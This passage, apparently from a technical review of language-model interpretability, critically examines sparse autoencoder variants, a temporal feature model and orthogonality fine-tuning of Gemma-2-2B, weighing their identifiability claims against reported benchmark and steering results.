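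The argument can fail if changes come in fixed sizes. Suppose gender and language always change by exactly 1, in the same direction. An entry equal to gender minus language is then zero in every pair where both change. A code with this entry and an ordinary gender entry also has 4/3 non-zero entries on average, so this incorrect code meets the limit too. Joshi and colleagues list finite sets of values among the cases their theorem doesn't cover, and a switch from English to French is close to such a case.

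The independence assumption rules out superposition, the main difficulty for ordinary SAEs, among the concepts that change, because independent directions can't outnumber dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which is ample for a data set about gender and language. Joshi and colleagues suggest one could also pair arbitrary texts, but two random Wikipedia passages differ in many ways. Across a large collection, the changing concepts could easily exceed 2,304, so the guarantee is most credible for narrow questions.

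The SSAE experiments used the final layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The score in the table is the correlation between the code's entries and known concept labels after one-to-one matching, so 1 is perfect. Each comparison is with the best of four other SAEs, one of which was pretrained on large data sets.

| Data | Gemma-2-2B: SSAE | Gemma-2-2B: best other SAE | Pythia-70M: SSAE | Pythia-70M: best other SAE |
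|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| French and German, correlated | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

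The SSAE does best in all comparisons except one. Its only large lead is for correlated languages on Gemma-2-2B, and that lead almost disappears on Pythia-70M. A classifier trained on the labels scored 1.00 for sycophancy on Gemma-2-2B, so the activations contained information that the SSAE did not capture.

These scores are weak evidence for the theorem, because the SSAEs in the language model experiments had as many features as the activations have dimensions, far more than the number of changing concepts. In a separate test on the four word-pair data sets, scores were about 0.99 when the width was correct and between 0.70 and 0.76 when it was larger. When only one concept changes in the data, the correct width is one feature, and there are no other changing concepts for it to mix.

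Joshi and colleagues also steered with the learned directions. They added a concept's direction to a text's activation and measured how close the result came to the activation of a text in which only that concept had changed. SSAE directions came closer than those of the other SAEs, most clearly when several concepts changed or were correlated. A direction for "English to French" learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where SAE directions did no better than simple baselines. Steering was more accurate with a larger width, even though the match with the labels got worse, so accurate steering doesn't require one feature per concept.

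In a test on generated text, they steered Gemma with the SSAE feature that correlated most with gender labels. This made the model use female pronouns for people in male-dominated professions, and it required a lower steering strength than a feature from Gemma Scope did. Choosing the SSAE feature required labels, although training the SSAE did not.

Joshi and colleagues chose the learning rate and the sparsity limit by how well five seeds agreed, so agreement among those seeds can't count as a separate success. The match with the concept labels is a separate test, because the labels weren't used to make that choice. On the two data sets they plot, settings that produced better agreement usually also produced a better match with the labels, which supports using agreement to choose settings.

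### Features linked across tokens

An ordinary SAE treats each token's activation as a separate data point and ignores the order of the tokens. Song (2026), in the blog post *Understanding Language Models 2*, describes a model that uses this order. It assumes that a feature's strength depends on the features at earlier tokens and on other features at the same token:

z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + B₂z_{t−2} + … + Mz_t + ε_t

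x_t = Az_t

x_t is the activation at token t, and z_t is the list of feature strengths. The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the delayed effects, M contains the effects within a token, and ε_t is whatever the other terms don't predict. Training estimates all of these together and favours solutions with few effects.

The plane example shows how token order can help. Suppose the activations fill the plane evenly, so the true directions can't be found from the separate points. Suppose also that the strength along the east axis persists from one token to the next with a correlation of 0.9, as a topic might, while the correlation along the north axis is only 0.1. Halfway between the two axes, the correlation is 0.5. The axes are the directions with the highest and lowest correlations, so they can be identified from the sequence.

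If both features persisted equally, the order of the data would not help to separate them. The method therefore also assumes that the unpredicted parts ε_t are independent of each other and over time, and that they are not Gaussian. The last assumption helps because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, while most other distributions have a recognisable orientation. Under these assumptions, and further conditions on the rank and stability of the process, the theory describes exactly which ambiguities remain. If the effects are also sparse enough, it determines the individual features or, failing that, the subspaces that contain them.

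On real text, the method found that features for nationality words such as "Japanese" had a delayed effect on features for the nouns that often follow them. Features for formal, institutional language had a similar effect on features for later formal verbs. Within a token, the method linked a feature for months to one for full dates, and features for overlapping kinds of legal citation to each other.

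The links within a token may reflect the dictionary more than the language model. Feature splitting would produce a feature for months and one for full dates, for example, and these would be related even if the model used a single feature for dates. The linear equations are also a strong simplification, because they give each earlier feature a fixed effect, while in a language model the influence of one token on another depends on the rest of the text.

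Song recommends first establishing that features are stable, then studying the relations between them, and only then intervening on the model. By this standard, the temporal model still needs a comparison across seeds, which the post doesn't report. Training the model several times and checking whether both the features and the links recur would directly test the identifiability claim.

### Changing the language model

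All these methods try to find features that the language model already has. It is also possible to change the model so that its features are easier to find. In Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, the researchers started with an existing TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and k = 20. They trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on the overlap between features:

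L = ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ cos²(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of features in the dictionary, whereas the iSAE penalises overlap only among features that are active together or nearly so. The researchers then fixed the dictionary and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, so that later layers receive only the reconstruction. Finally, they trained the SAE's encoder and small adjustments to the model's attention layers so that the model would predict text well with the SAE in place.

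Adapting the model this way removes one of the main obstacles to applying the uniqueness theorems. An ordinary SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, and the model may use that part. In the adapted model, the input to the later layers is exactly a sum of at most 20 features plus a fixed offset, so there is no unexplained part for them to use.

Barez and colleagues write that joint fine-tuning under an orthogonality constraint gives activations a unique feature representation that can be reliably recovered. The theorem in Miller and colleagues' appendix supports this only under strict conditions. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features, every code with at most k active features is unique when

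k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For k = 20, uniqueness is guaranteed only if μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two features, is at most about 0.026. Every pair must then be within 1.5 degrees of perpendicular. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.020, so the allowed range is narrow. Random directions would have a μ of about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only for k up to 4.

The penalty is unlikely to achieve this, because it reduces the total overlap rather than the largest overlap. Each training step also samples only 1,024 features to save computation, so any particular pair of near-duplicates is sampled together about once in 4,100 steps. Codes may still be unique for most activations in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

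Unique codes would also leave the dictionary undetermined, because they are unique only for a given dictionary. Here the dictionary comes from one SAE that existed before the fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues trained four versions with different penalties, and the features they examined kept the same position and meaning in all of them. But all four versions started from the same SAE, which could explain the agreement. Starting from an SAE trained with a different seed might produce a different dictionary and a language model adapted to it.

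The benefits Miller and colleagues report concern interventions. They found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved 30 word problems, 3,960 cases in all. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on mathematics problems and the quality of the features' explanations were about the same for all versions.

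The evidence that other features were less affected is more mixed. One measure is the share of the original answer's wording that survives the swap in the same order. It was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. If orthogonality helped, the weaker penalties should have produced at least part of the benefit.

### Does the adapted model explain the original?

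The features describe the fine-tuned model, and the original may work differently even if both are equally accurate. Before fine-tuning, layer 14 could use anything in a 2,304-dimensional activation. Afterwards, it could use only what 20 features conveyed, and the attention layers had adjusted to that limit. Training may have made the directions of two concepts nearly perpendicular even though they overlapped in the original model.

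Whether this matters depends on which model people use. If a company deploys the adapted model, its features are part of the computation the company wants to understand, and the original is irrelevant. The adapted model would have to perform well on all its intended tasks, but Miller and colleagues trained and evaluated theirs on mathematics. If an auditor has to explain a model already in use, the adapted copy can only suggest hypotheses about that model.

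One could test those hypotheses by measuring how much of the original model's activations the new dictionary explains, and then repeating the name swaps in the original model along the same directions. If the effects were similar in both models, the fine-tuning would mostly have made existing features easier to isolate. If the effects appeared only in the adapted model, the fine-tuning would have created the features.
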